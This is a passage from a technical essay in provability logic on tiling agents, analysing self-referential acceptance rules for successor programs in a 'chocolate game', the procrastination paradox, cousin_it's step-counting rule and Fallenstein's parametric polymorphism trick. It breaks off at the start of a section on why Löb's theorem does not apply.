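A sentence can thus be true but unprovable if it fails at some low level. An example is G(M), where M is the program from the previous section that accepts the refuser only if it finds a proof of □⊥. G(M) is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥, which is false at level 1 and true at every other level, so B rejects M.

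### Good programs and safe programs

If T is sound, every good program is directly safe, but some directly safe programs are not good. Let P be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts only M. P is directly safe, because M says yes to chocolate and never accepts any program. But G(P) is equivalent to □G(M), which is equivalent to □□⊥ by the formalised version of Löb's theorem, so G(P) is false.

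G(Y₃) is also equivalent to □□⊥. T therefore proves that G(P) and G(Y₃) are equivalent, even though every chain from P is harmless and Y₃ leads to a refusal in two handovers. G can be false of a program because the program has a bad descendant or because it has a harmless successor that T cannot certify, so the falsity of G does not show that anything will go wrong.

In the other direction, a footnote to *Working through a small tiling result* explains that G(X) gives us only nested proofs that the later programs output yes, and that we need some trust in T to remove the nesting.

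### What T does not prove about the G-agent

G(B) is true at every level, but Safe₂(B) is false at level 0. So T proves that B is good, but does not prove that even B's immediate successors will say yes to chocolate. Such a proof would prove T's own consistency. B therefore accepts its copy without any proof that the copy is safe beyond the copy's own answer to the chocolate question.

If B accepts Y, then T has proved G(Y), and therefore that Y outputs yes. The gap concerns programs that B rejects. T cannot prove that B will not accept the refuser, Y₁, because that would require proving that T has no proof of G(Y₁).

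Barasz and colleagues encounter the same limit in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Yet PA does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. Proving this requires knowing that PA has no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot.

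In a series of theories, PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. This axiom amounts to ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, where □ stands for provability in PA. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

When T is PA, the same series measures what we can prove about B. For n ≥ 2, PA+(n−1) proves Safeₙ(B), because it has ¬□ⁿ⁻¹⊥ as an axiom. PA+(n−2) does not prove Safeₙ(B), because it could then prove its own consistency. So PA+1 proves that B's immediate successors say yes, PA+2 also proves this for their successors, and each further handover requires another axiom.

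The combination of all these theories proves Safeₙ(B) for each particular n, but it does not prove the single statement that B is directly safe. That statement implies ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n, and from this the combined theory could prove its own consistency, since a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the axioms.

### What an outside observer can conclude

An observer who trusts T can show that B is safe by a shorter argument, because the observer may assume □φ → φ for any φ. Applying this repeatedly to □ⁿ⊥ gives □ⁿ⁻¹⊥, then □ⁿ⁻²⊥, and finally ⊥. So ¬□ⁿ⊥ holds for every n, and B's safety follows directly.

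The logic GLS formalises this kind of reasoning. *Semantical cut-elimination for the provability logic of true arithmetic* (Kashima and Kato, 2023) describes it as an extension of GL that formalises arithmetical truth. GLS adds □φ → φ to the theorems of GL. It must drop the rule that lets us put a box in front of any theorem, because the observer believes □φ → φ but does not claim that T proves it.

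If we keep both the axiom and the rule, Löb's theorem makes every sentence a theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that standard logics of knowledge have this problem when their language allows self-referential sentences, because they assume that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem.

The observer can also be a formal theory, such as Fallenstein's PA(1), whose extra axioms are stated for formulas with a variable. These axioms are stronger than those of PA+1 because they include "if PA proves G(Y), then G(Y)" for every program Y. Ordinary induction along a chain from B then shows that every program in the chain is good. B is good, and if one program is good, then PA proves that the next one is good, so the next one is good too. Every program in the chain therefore outputs yes, so PA(1) proves Safe(B) for the G-agent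 that works in PA.

A direct agent working in PA(1) therefore accepts this G-agent. The handover lowers the theory by one level, as handovers from direct agents do. After that, exact copies of B can succeed one another forever with no further loss.

### How much more trust the G-agent needs

The direct agent A also depends on T, and with the deadline in place we can say how much. If a program Y is not directly safe, some finite chain from Y ends in a refusal. T can check that chain, so it proves ¬Safe(Y). If A nevertheless accepted Y, T would also prove Safe(Y), and would be inconsistent. A consistent T is therefore enough to make A directly safe. Conversely, if T is inconsistent, A accepts the refuser. So T proves

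Safe(A) ↔ ¬□⊥.

The earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory misleading the direct agent used a program that searches forever when offered chocolate. Under the deadline, this program counts as a refuser, so the example no longer works. The equivalence depends on safety being a property that a finite run can refute, unlike the property of eventually achieving a goal.

Consistency therefore guarantees safety for chains of any length with A, but for only two programs with B, and each further program requires a stronger assumption. A proves Safe(Y), a direct claim about what will happen in the game, so a single bad chain contradicts it. B proves G(Y), which is mostly a claim about what T proves, so a bad chain contradicts it only if T's claims about its own proofs are also correct.

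An unsound theory shows the difference. Let T′ be T with the false axiom □⊥, and let A′ and B′ be the direct agent and the G-agent that use T′. T′ is consistent, so A′ is directly safe and B′ rejects the refuser. But T′ proves its own inconsistency, because it proves that T is inconsistent and that T′ contains T. In T′, "Y₂ is good" is equivalent to "T′ is inconsistent", so T′ proves that Y₂ is good. B′ therefore accepts Y₂, and Y₂ accepts the refuser.

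Level 1 of the table describes T′. More generally, level k describes the theory we get by adding the axiom □ᵏ⊥ to T. That theory's G-agent passes the Safeₙ test for every n up to k + 1 and fails it at n = k + 2. With k = 100, the first refusal comes at the 102nd program, so a test that followed every chain for a hundred programs would find nothing wrong, even though the agent's theory contains a false axiom.

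### If T is inconsistent

At level 0 of the table, T is inconsistent and B accepts every program. Every claim of the form □G(Y) is then true, so a program is good if and only if it says yes to chocolate. B is therefore still good.

Seeing a direct agent accept its copy would prove that T is inconsistent, but seeing a G-agent accept its copy would not be evidence for or against T's consistency.

A proof in T that B is safe would not help. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory trivially proves its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency gives us no reason to believe the theory is consistent. Safe₂(B) is equivalent to T's consistency, so the same is true of a proof of Safe₂(B) in T. In fact, such a proof would show that T is inconsistent.

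If T is inconsistent, limiting the proof search delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. When every contradiction in T takes far more than k symbols to derive, the bounded agent Bₖ from the previous section rejects the refuser. But for reasonably large k, Bₖ accepts B, whose search has no limit. B then accepts the refuser, so the third program in the chain refuses chocolate.

If T is sound, limiting the proof search also lets T prove safety one step further. As with Fallenstein's AI(7), T can check by brute force that every program that Bₖ accepts outputs yes, so T proves Safe₂(Bₖ), though the proof may be far too long for Bₖ to find. If Bₖ accepts B, T does not prove Safe₃(Bₖ), because it would then also prove Safe₂(B), which it does not.

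### Two readings of self-acceptance

In Payor's reading, an agent does not need a proof of safety in advance. B knows that every successor it accepts will come with a proof of goodness, and under the new definition, in the words of *Working through a small tiling result*, "now this fact is considered sufficient for trust". Much reasonable delegation works this way, since an agent that hands over a task cannot examine arguments its successor has not yet found and can only require that there will be some. If T is sound, B is directly safe, and so is every program it accepts.

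A critic can reply that B has not come to trust T in any sense that B could state. T still does not prove that its theorems are true, or even that they are consistent. The definition of G does not require T to prove this, yet B's code accepts Y when given a proof of G(Y). On this reading, trust in T is built into B's design instead of being part of what must be proved, and B would apply the same rule even if T were unsound.

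The critic is right about what T proves, but the original design already required some of that trust. The direct agent also acts on proofs without a proof that they lead to true conclusions, and its safety depends on an assumption, ¬□⊥, that T cannot prove. Under the new definition, safety depends on the whole series ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on. A designer who believes that T is sound already accepts these additional assumptions, so B's ability to accept its copy is a clear gain. If the designer is confident only that T is consistent, the guarantee covers B and its immediate successors but not the programs after them.

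## Self-referential conditions that approve bad agents

The G-agent accepts its copy because the definition of G requires a program's successors to be provably good in the same sense. Other definitions that refer to themselves in this way certify programs that no designer would want, even when T is sound. Each definition below differs from a workable one in a single clause or connective.

### Without the chocolate clause

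Suppose we drop the requirement that a good program say yes to chocolate. What remains is

G⁻(X) ↔ □G⁻(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts.

The diagonal lemma supplies this formula, as it supplied G. The condition looks incomplete but not absurd, since a good program still hands over only to programs that come with a proof. However, T proves that every program meets it. Let E be the sentence "for every program X, G⁻(X)".

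| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □E → □G⁻(Y), for every Y | a general statement implies its instances; D1 and D2 |
| 2 | □E → G⁻(X), for every X | line 1 and the equation for G⁻ |
| 3 | □E → E | line 2 |
| 4 | E | Löb's theorem |

So an agent that accepts Y whenever T proves G⁻(Y) accepts every agent, including the refuser. The posts on the chocolate game do not discuss this variant.

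For a program that accepts only exact copies of itself, the condition reduces to p ↔ □p, which is the equation for Henkin's sentence. We learn nothing about the world from a proof of such a sentence, because it states only that it is provable. G⁻ extends this to all programs.

The program Q satisfied the same equation for G, but only because T had already verified that Q says yes to chocolate. Let c be the sentence "this program says yes to chocolate". For any program that accepts only its exact copies, the equation for G has the form

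p ↔ (c and □p),

and its solution is "c and □c". We can check this by putting the solution in place of p on the right-hand side, since □(c and □c) is equivalent to □c by D3. By the de Jongh–Sambin theorem there is no other solution. If the program refuses chocolate, c is false and so is p. All the content of p comes from the direct clause c, and without that clause there is none.

The box does not cause this problem. Direct safety would be just as empty without its chocolate clause, because a chain cannot go wrong if no program in it has to do anything. But the plain condition "X is good iff every successor it accepts is good" also fits a strict property that a designer might have meant, that every chain from X eventually ends. Adding the box rules out this strict reading, because T then proves that all programs qualify.

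### "If I win, my successor wins"

cousin_it's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* compares the programs in the chocolate game to strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Accepting nobody corresponds to defecting, accepting only identical source code to cooperating only with exact copies, and accepting provable winners to simulating the opponent. In looking for a counterpart to programs like FairBot, which cooperate on the strength of a proof, cousin_it first tried a rule that turns out to be disastrous.

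Let N be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if T proves

Safe(N) → Safe(Y).

Under this rule, N accepts its own copy, because Safe(N) → Safe(N) is a tautology, and it accepts every program that T proves safe. It also seems prudent to require that a successor be safe if its parent is, but the rule leads N to accept the refuser R too. The post attributes this to "Loebian reasons" without giving the steps, which are as follows.

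| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(Safe(N) → Safe(R)) → N accepts R | N's source code |
| 2 | N accepts R → ¬Safe(N) | the chain N, R ends in a refusal |
| 3 | ¬Safe(N) → (Safe(N) → Safe(R)) | an implication with a false condition is true |
| 4 | □(Safe(N) → Safe(R)) → (Safe(N) → Safe(R)) | lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Safe(N) → Safe(R) | Löb's theorem |

N finds this proof and accepts R. Nothing is wrong with T. The implication on line 5 is true, but only because N acts on it and so becomes a loser. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same loop makes a sentence about cooperation true because both programs cooperate.

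The same argument works for any program Y, not just the refuser. The unfolding rule gives "if N accepts Y, then Safe(N) → Safe(Y)", which is all that line 4 needs. So N accepts every program.

An agent's test can sometimes mention the agent itself, because the same rule works with G in place of Safe. Let N* say yes to chocolate and accept Y if and only if T proves G(N*) → G(Y). We argue in T and assume □G(N*).

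1. If N* accepts Y, then □(G(N*) → G(Y)), by N*'s source code.
2. Combining this with □G(N*) by D2 gives □G(Y).
3. So N* says yes to chocolate and every program it accepts is provably good, which is G(N*).

T therefore proves □G(N*) → G(N*), and by Löb's theorem it proves G(N*). So T proves G(N*) → G(Y) exactly when it proves G(Y), which means N* accepts the same programs as the G-agent. The posts don't include this derivation either.

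N and N* differ in line 2 of the table. T can prove that accepting the refuser would make N unsafe. For N*, T can prove only that accepting the refuser would make G(N*) imply □⊥. To conclude that G(N*) is then false, T would have to prove its own consistency. The same limitation that prevents the direct agent from accepting its copy therefore keeps N* from accepting every agent.

cousin_it repaired the rule in another way, by comparing how many steps N and Y each need to fail.

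### A button that nobody presses

Now we change the goal. In place of chocolate there is a button, and each program either presses it or names a successor and hands over. The designer wants some program in the chain to press the button and does not care which one. By analogy with G, we might define

Gᵇ(X) ↔ X presses the button, or X hands over to some Y with □Gᵇ(Y).

The procrastinator is a program that always hands over to an exact copy of itself. It never presses, so its equation reduces to Gᵇ(X) ↔ □Gᵇ(X). This is Henkin's equation again, and T proves that the procrastinator is good. The procrastinator meets the definition of good, so the soundness of T doesn't prevent this proof.

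The procrastinator was built to do nothing, but an agent with better intentions behaves the same way. Let Z be a program that searches for a proof of Gᵇ(Z) with at most k symbols. If it finds one, it hands over to its copy, and otherwise it presses the button. T can read this off Z's source code:

Z presses the button, or Z hands over to Z and □Gᵇ(Z).

By the equation for Gᵇ, this statement is equivalent to Gᵇ(Z), so T proves Gᵇ(Z) without Löb's theorem. The proof is short because it doesn't simulate the search. For reasonably large k, Z finds this proof and hands over, and every copy after it does the same. As a result, no copy ever presses the button, although that is Z's default action.

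Unlike G⁻, Gᵇ does have a direct clause, "X presses the button". But "or" connects this clause to the rest, where G has "and". Let c now be "this program presses the button". For a program whose only possible successor is its copy, and which always either presses or hands over, the equation becomes

p ↔ (c or □p).

Since □p implies p, p follows by Löb's theorem whatever c is, so the direct clause no longer has any effect. In the chocolate game, every program has to meet the direct clause itself, but here each program can avoid it by passing the task on.

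### The procrastination paradox

*The Procrastination Paradox*, a 2013 note by Yudkowsky, describes a well-known failure related to this one. The note writes up work from workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Fallenstein and Soares give a version of the paradox for their agent, which compares each proposed action with a fallback. The agent's goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now, which is its fallback, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its source code unchanged.

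Suppose the agent's theory includes the assumption that whatever the theory proves is true. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. If I do nothing now, then at the next step I will either press the button or do nothing again.
2. I will do nothing again only if I have proved that this is at least as good as pressing.
3. What I prove is true, so in that case the button will still be pressed eventually.
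4. Doing nothing now is therefore as good as pressing now.

The agent does nothing, and since every later step is identical, it never presses.

A theory with this assumption about itself is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so the formal version of the story may seem unsurprising. Fallenstein and Soares reply that the informal reasoning requires only enough trust in the reasoning of one's successor, and does not depend on the details of formal proof. They report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs to get around Löb's theorem, is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

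The paradox also doesn't require an inconsistent theory. Yudkowsky's note presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, all extending PA, each of which proves that the next is sound. The theorem shows that such theories have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which the axioms hold, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains elements larger than every ordinary number. The theories may therefore be consistent, but they are false of the ordinary numbers.

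The button example gives a short argument for this, provided that a computer can list the series. At each time n, an agent presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent presses. (As in cousin_it's game, an oracle reports what the theories prove.) Tₙ can prove that a later agent presses, because either the agent at time n + 1 presses or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later one does, and Tₙ trusts that proof. So the agent at time n does not press. The same holds at every n, so nobody ever presses and all the theories have proved something false. The claim can still be true in a nonstandard model, where an agent presses at a "time" after all the ordinary ones.

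*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two kinds of agents that trust their future selves. Those that do so because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so without any reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and put tasks off forever. The agent Z belongs to neither group, because its theory is sound, so everything it proves is true. The problem is that a program can meet the definition of a good program while postponing the task forever.

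Fallenstein and Soares also point out a benefit of the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates. If the agent uses ordinary set theory with no added assumption of trust, the argument for doing nothing fails and the agent presses the button. They conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The good-predicate avoids the paradox in the chocolate game, but its counterpart for the button does not.

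Suppose a direct agent in the button game searches for a proof in T, at most k symbols long, that its copy or some later program will press the button. If it finds one, it hands over to the copy. Otherwise it presses the button itself. If the search succeeded, every copy would also hand over and nobody would press, so T would have proved a falsehood. If T is sound, then, no such proof exists within the limit, and the agent gets the right result by pressing at once because it cannot approve its copy.

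### Safety goals and eventual goals

Assuming that T is sound is enough to secure G but not Gᵇ, because the two goals fail in different ways. A breach of safety happens at some finite step and implies a statement of inconsistency (□ⁿ⁻¹⊥ if the nth program refuses), which is false if T is sound.

Postponement never leaves such a trace. After n handovers by the procrastinator, we have nested proofs that the current program is good and a record showing that nobody has pressed yet. These are compatible because a good program may hand over. However large n is, the record is consistent with somebody pressing later, so the failure appears only in the infinite chain as a whole.

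Computer scientists who verify programs call goals of the first kind safety properties and goals of the second kind liveness properties. Any violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps. A liveness property, such as "the button eventually gets pressed", can still come true after any finite run.

If T is sound, Gᵇ guarantees that the chain never stops with the button unpressed, because a good program that does not press it hands over to a good program. Either some program presses the button or the handovers go on forever. This safety property is weaker than what the designer wanted.

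The two goals need different readings of their plain definitions, the ones without boxes. For chocolate, the right reading was the most permissive one, direct safety. Under the button's plain definition, X is good if it presses or hands over to a good program. Several properties also fit this definition. The strictest is "some program in the chain presses", and the most permissive adds "or the chain never ends". For the button, the designer needs the strictest reading. But when a program hands over only to copies of itself, a box in front of the recursive clause always selects the most permissive reading, because Löb's theorem turns "good if provably good" into "good".

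One way to select the strict reading is to replace □ in Gᵇ with ¬□¬, which requires only that T does not refute the successor's goodness. The procrastinator's equation becomes p ↔ ¬□¬p, so ¬p is equivalent to □¬p. By Löb's theorem, T proves ¬p, and the procrastinator is not good. But the new condition is almost useless to an agent that acts on proofs, because the agent could approve only programs that press the button themselves. If X instead hands over to a program that presses immediately, X is good exactly when T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

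### Deadlines, discounts and step limits

The simplest repair is to turn the eventual goal into a safety goal by setting a deadline. We define a separate condition for each number of programs that may still act:

- Gᵇ₁(X) holds iff X presses the button.
- Gᵇₙ₊₁(X) holds iff X presses the button, or hands over to some Y with □Gᵇₙ(Y).

Each condition in this list mentions only the one before it, so none refers to itself. For the procrastinator, Gᵇ₁ is false, Gᵇ₂ is equivalent to □⊥ (the statement that T is inconsistent), and in general Gᵇₙ is equivalent to □ⁿ⁻¹⊥. A sound T proves none of these statements, so an agent that relies on these conditions never hands over to the procrastinator. If Gᵇₙ(X) holds and T is sound, one of the first n programs in the chain presses.

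Agents with a deadline may still delay until the last possible step. Let D₁ be a program that presses the button immediately. For larger n, let Dₙ hand over to Dₙ₋₁ if it finds a short proof that Dₙ₋₁ meets its own deadline, and press the button otherwise. Each of these proofs is easy to find, so D₁₀₀ starts a chain of 99 handovers, and only D₁, the last program allowed to act, presses the button.

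The count must also go down at every handover, so Dₙ cannot pass control to an exact copy unless the program reads the remaining time from an external clock. This resembles the descent through weaker theories in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, where AI(7) could hand over only seven times, but here only the time runs down and every program keeps the same theory T. This limit matters little for a task that is finished once somebody presses the button. Successors must not be able to reset the count, because if each program could choose a new deadline for the next, they could go on postponing forever.

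Fallenstein and Soares offer a less abrupt repair by discounting the future. Their modified agent assigns each time step a value between 0 and 1 and adds these values up, using weights whose total is finite. To test a proposal, we can assume that it earns the maximum at every step after some time. If its total is still less than what the fallback has earned by some finite time, the proposal is worse than the fallback. A finite calculation can therefore reveal any shortfall, as long as the values and weights are computable fractions and the weights have a computable total.

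For example, let the weights be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and let each step earn its weight if somebody has pressed the button by then. Pressing at once earns 2 in total, while waiting one step can earn at most 1, so the agent can see immediately that waiting is worse. The claim that one action is at least as good as another now has the form "no shortfall appears at any time". Agents using the infinite sequence of sound theories mentioned earlier can trust their successors' proofs of such claims, so they can keep justifying successors without running into the paradox.

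However, discounting changes the goal. A designer who has no preference about when the button is pressed must pretend to have one, and benefits in the far future count for almost nothing. This is acceptable for a button, but harder to accept if the goal is to preserve something valuable for as long as possible.

The doubling game raised a similar worry before the 2013 note. A program that keeps meeting its own copy can double the score forever and never collect the winnings. Fallenstein's post first stipulated a small chance in every round that Professor Quirrell would end the game and pay out anyway, then added a commenter's point that this provision was unnecessary. The game's definition of safety only excludes self-destruction, so endless doubling counts as safe with or without the provision. The provision affects whether the player ever gets paid, because it lets Quirrell end the game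 if the program never does.

Fallenstein's constant K, an unspecified number of steps, does not make the eventual goal easier to delegate. Suppose an agent hands over only to programs that it can prove will press the button within K further handovers. A proof about K remains valid, in a suitable theory from Fallenstein's sequence, when we replace K with any number, including 0. But "within 0 further handovers" means that the successor presses the button itself. The agent therefore avoids procrastination, but it can delegate only to programs that act at once. By contrast, "safe for K steps" requires nothing when K = 0, so a safety argument can lose one step at each handover and remain valid.

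## Conditions that count the steps to failure

The G-agent accepts its copy because G replaces direct safety with a claim about proofs. Two other designs keep direct safety as the standard but apply it in stages by counting how many programs can act before one refuses chocolate. cousin_it's 2017 design repairs the rule "if I win, my successor wins", which accepted every program. Fallenstein's 2012 design adds an unspecified number K to the agent's theory.

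### cousin_it's rule

The step-counting agent, S, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if T proves the following condition, which we call Step(Y):

for every n, Safeₙ(S) → Safeₙ(Y).

So Y must not be able to fail in fewer steps than S can. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* summarizes this as "X doesn't move toward losing", where X is the agent. The condition mentions S, so S has to reconstruct its own source code, as the program Q does.

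A step here is one program in a chain. A commenter who took it to mean a step of computation thought the rule would fail for a program Y that runs S to completion and then says no to chocolate. Y always computes for longer than S, so T would prove that Y cannot lose in fewer steps, even though Y does lose. cousin_it replied that a program loses in one step if it says no and in two if it accepts a program that says no, however long the computations take.

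S accepts its copy because Step(S) is a tautology. It also accepts every program that T directly proves safe, because an implication follows from its conclusion.

cousin_it's proof that S is directly safe goes by induction and assumes that T is sound:

1. S says yes to chocolate, so Safe₁(S) holds.
2. Suppose that Safeₙ(S) holds and S accepts Y. Then T proves Step(Y), and Step(Y) is true because T is sound. So Safeₙ(Y) holds.
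3. Every program that S accepts is therefore safe for n steps. Putting S in front adds one step, so Safeₙ₊₁(S) holds.

If T is consistent, counting the steps prevents S from accepting the refuser R. Under the earlier rule, accepting R made the agent unsafe, which made "if I am safe, R is safe" true. Accepting R would also make S unsafe, but only at the second step. The n = 1 case of Step(R) is Safe₁(S) → Safe₁(R), which T refutes because S says yes and R says no.

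The loop through Löb's theorem breaks for the same reason. Under the earlier rule, T could prove that if S accepts Y, the tested implication is true. Here, if S accepts Y, the unfolding rule gives only Safeₙ₊₁(S) → Safeₙ(Y). Step(Y) requires Safeₙ(S) → Safeₙ(Y), which is one step more than T can prove.

### The same safety depth as the G-agent

For the G-agent B, T proves Safeₙ(B) ↔ ¬□ⁿ⁻¹⊥. The same formula holds for S, although the post does not derive it. We keep the deadline for answering the chocolate question so that every refusal can be checked in T.

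Suppose that S accepts Y and that some chain of at most n programs from Y ends in a refusal.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(Safeₙ(S) → Safeₙ(Y)) | S's source code |
| 2 | □¬Safeₙ(Y) | T can check the bad chain |
| 3 | □¬Safeₙ(S) | lines 1 and 2 |

For n = 1, T proves Safe₁(S), so line 3 gives □⊥. Hence ¬□⊥ → Safe₂(S), and T proves this implication. For n = 2, T refutes Safe₂(S) by line 3, so by the same implication T also proves □⊥, which means that □□⊥ holds. Hence ¬□□⊥ → Safe₃(S). Each further step adds one box.

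For the converse we use the programs Yₖ from the earlier derivation, where Y₁ is the refuser and each later Yₖ accepts only the one before it. Yₖ is safe for fewer than k steps and no more, so Step(Yₖ) amounts to ¬Safeₖ(S). T refutes this for k = 1, so S accepts Y₁ exactly when □⊥ holds, and Safe₂(S) then fails. It follows that S accepts Y₂ exactly when □□⊥ holds, and Safe₃(S) then fails. Continuing in this way, we get

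Safeₙ(S) ↔ ¬□ⁿ⁻¹⊥, for each n ≥ 1.

The two arguments above show that if T proves the formula holds for every n, then it does. By Löb's theorem, T therefore has a single proof that covers every n.

Two programmers who implement the rule separately therefore get compatible agents. The agents' step conditions refer to different source codes, S and S′, but T proves that Safeₙ(S) and Safeₙ(S′) are equivalent for every n. This makes the step conditions equivalent, so each agent accepts the other.

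### The question cousin_it left open

In a comment, cousin_it compared Wei Dai's subset rule with this one and asked whether the two programs accept each other and whether they are equivalent. cousin_it also reported finding a program that S accepts and Wei Dai's does not, but left the example for readers to find. Since Wei Dai's program accepts the same successors as B, we can answer the question by comparing S with B.

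S accepts everything that B accepts. To prove this, let I be the statement "for every X, if G(X), then Step(X)". We argue in T and assume □I and G(X).

1. If X accepts Y, then □G(Y), by the equation for G.
2. Combining □G(Y) with □I gives □Step(Y), so S accepts Y as well.
3. Take any chain from X and put S in the place of X. By step 2, the result is a chain from S of the same length.
4. If Safeₙ(S) holds, every program in that chain says yes. X says yes too, by G(X), so Safeₙ(X) holds. This is Step(X).

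So T proves □I → I, and by Löb's theorem it proves I. Whenever T proves G(Y), it then also proves Step(Y). In particular, T proves G(B), so S accepts B.

The converse is false, as two harmless programs from earlier sections show. M answers yes to chocolate and accepts the refuser if and only if it finds a proof of □⊥ in T, which it never does. P also answers yes, and it accepts only M. The next table gives the condition under which each program is safe for n steps.

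| n | S | M | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | always | always |
| 2 | ¬□⊥ | ¬□□⊥ | always |
| 3 | ¬□□⊥ | ¬□□⊥ | ¬□□⊥ |
| 4 | ¬□□□⊥ | ¬□□⊥ | ¬□□⊥ |

S accepts a program if T proves, in one proof for all rows, that the entry for S implies the entry for that program. S accepts P because there is nothing to prove in the first two rows, the implication in the third is a tautology, and in every later row the entry for S is stronger than ¬□□⊥. S does not accept M because T would have to prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥ in the second row. By Löb's theorem, a sound T does not prove that.

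So S accepts P, but B rejects it because G(P) is false. B also rejects S, because if G(S) were true, every program that S accepts, including P, would be provably good. The two rules are therefore not equivalent, even though S accepts B.

The answer also holds in cousin_it's original setting, where programs can query an oracle about what T proves, because the proof of I never requires T to verify an acceptance. That setting also allows a simpler example, the program U, which accepts its one harmless successor only if T is consistent. U is provably safe, so S accepts it, but B rejects it.

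### Reaching a stronger theory through an intermediary

S accepts P and rejects M, but P accepts M. So a successor of S can do something that S would not do, and B never permits this. The step-counting rule relaxes, by an amount we can calculate, the restriction that Fallenstein criticised in Wei Dai's approach.

Let T⁺ again be T with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, and let B⁺ be its G-agent. S rejects B⁺, as B does. If T⁺ were inconsistent, which is equivalent to □□⊥, B⁺ would accept the refuser. To accept B⁺, S would therefore need a proof of ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, as it did for M.

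Now let P⁺ be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts only B⁺. P⁺ delays any failure by one step. It is certain to be safe for two steps, and it is safe for three if ¬□□⊥, for four if ¬□□□⊥, and so on. From the third row on, these conditions match the entries for S in the table, so T proves Step(P⁺) and S accepts P⁺. P⁺ then hands control to B⁺, an agent with a stronger theory than S.

Two intermediaries in a row allow S to reach an agent whose theory adds ¬□□⊥ to T, and each further intermediary adds one more level of consistency. The intermediaries make no choices, since each accepts a single program fixed in advance. S's refusal of B⁺ therefore concerns only how soon a failure could occur. Somebody still has to write the intermediaries and offer them to S.

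### Fallenstein's constant K and two mistaken proofs

cousin_it wondered whether the step-counting rule was related to Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. The name comes from programming languages, where a polymorphic function is one piece of code that works at many types. Fallenstein wanted one piece of reasoning that works at every level of the series PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on, in which each theory trusts the one before.

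*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* adds a constant symbol K to the language of arithmetic. The resulting theory, PA_K, has the axioms of PA plus "if PA(K) proves C, then C" for every formula C that does not contain K. The agent accepts a program p if it finds a proof in PA_K that p is safe for K steps, which in the chocolate game is a proof of Safe_K(p).

PA_K doesn't settle the value of K, so we can replace K with any particular number n throughout a proof that p is safe for K steps. The result is a proof in PA(n+1) that p is safe for n steps. This works for every n, so the half of the argument that says the agent accepts only safe programs was correct.

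The other half, that the agent accepts its copy, contained an error. Fallenstein used the template inside the theory with K − 1 in place of K. But the substitution was defined for numerals, which name definite numbers, and K − 1 is an expression whose value varies with K. Each trust axiom covers one fixed sentence, and no fixed sentence contains the right numeral for every K. When a commenter, vi21maobk9vp, questioned the step, Fallenstein tried to explain it and noticed the problem.

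The next day Fallenstein posted a draft of a second attempt, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012). It drops the series PA(n) and lets a theory refer to its own proofs, on condition that K goes down by one. For every sentence C(K), it has the axiom

if K > 0 and this theory proves C(K), then C(K − 1).

This version is sound, but Fallenstein found a gap in the proof of self-acceptance and added a note about it. The agent has to prove, in a single statement covering every program p it might accept, that if the theory proves p is safe for K steps, then p is safe for K − 1 steps. The draft's axioms let it prove this only for each p separately.

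### The repaired theory

In the final version of *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, the formula C may also contain a free variable x. The theory, which we call PPT (Fallenstein's abbreviation for "parametric polymorphism trick"), consists of PA and the following axiom for each such formula:

for every x, if K > 0 and PPT proves C(K, x), then C(K − 1, x).

Inside "PPT proves", x stands for the numeral of its value. The diagonal lemma allows the axiom to refer to the theory that contains it.

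To say that PPT is sound, we have to say what K means. Fallenstein shows, by induction on K, that all the axioms are true whichever natural number K stands for.

1. If K is 0, the condition K > 0 is false, so the new axioms hold trivially.
2. Suppose that the axioms are true when K is n. Logic preserves truth, so everything PPT proves is then true when K is n.
3. Now let K be n + 1, and suppose that PPT proves C(K, x). The claim that such a proof exists contains only the code number of C, so it does not depend on the value of K. By step 2, C(n, x) is true.
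4. When K is n + 1, K − 1 is n, so C(K − 1, x) is the statement C(n, x). The axiom is therefore true.

Let the K-agent say yes to chocolate and accept Y if and only if PPT proves Safe_K(Y). If it accepts Y, then Safe_K(Y) is true for every value of K, so Y is directly safe. The K-agent is therefore directly safe too. It accepts its copy if PPT proves that the K-agent itself satisfies Safe_K.

| Line | PPT proves | Reason |
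|---|---|---|
| 1 | if the K-agent accepts Y, then PPT proves Safe_K(Y), for every Y | source code |
| 2 | if K > 0 and PPT proves Safe_K(Y), then Safe_K₋₁(Y), for every Y | the axiom for Safe_K(x) |
| 3 | if K > 0, every program that the K-agent accepts is safe for K − 1 steps | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | the K-agent says yes to chocolate | its run on that question |
| 5 | the K-agent is safe for K steps | lines 3 and 4; trivial if K is 0 |

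The agent loses one step by using the trust axiom and regains it by answering the chocolate question correctly. This proof, like the one for the G-agent, works no matter how many theorems the agent or its successor examines.

### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

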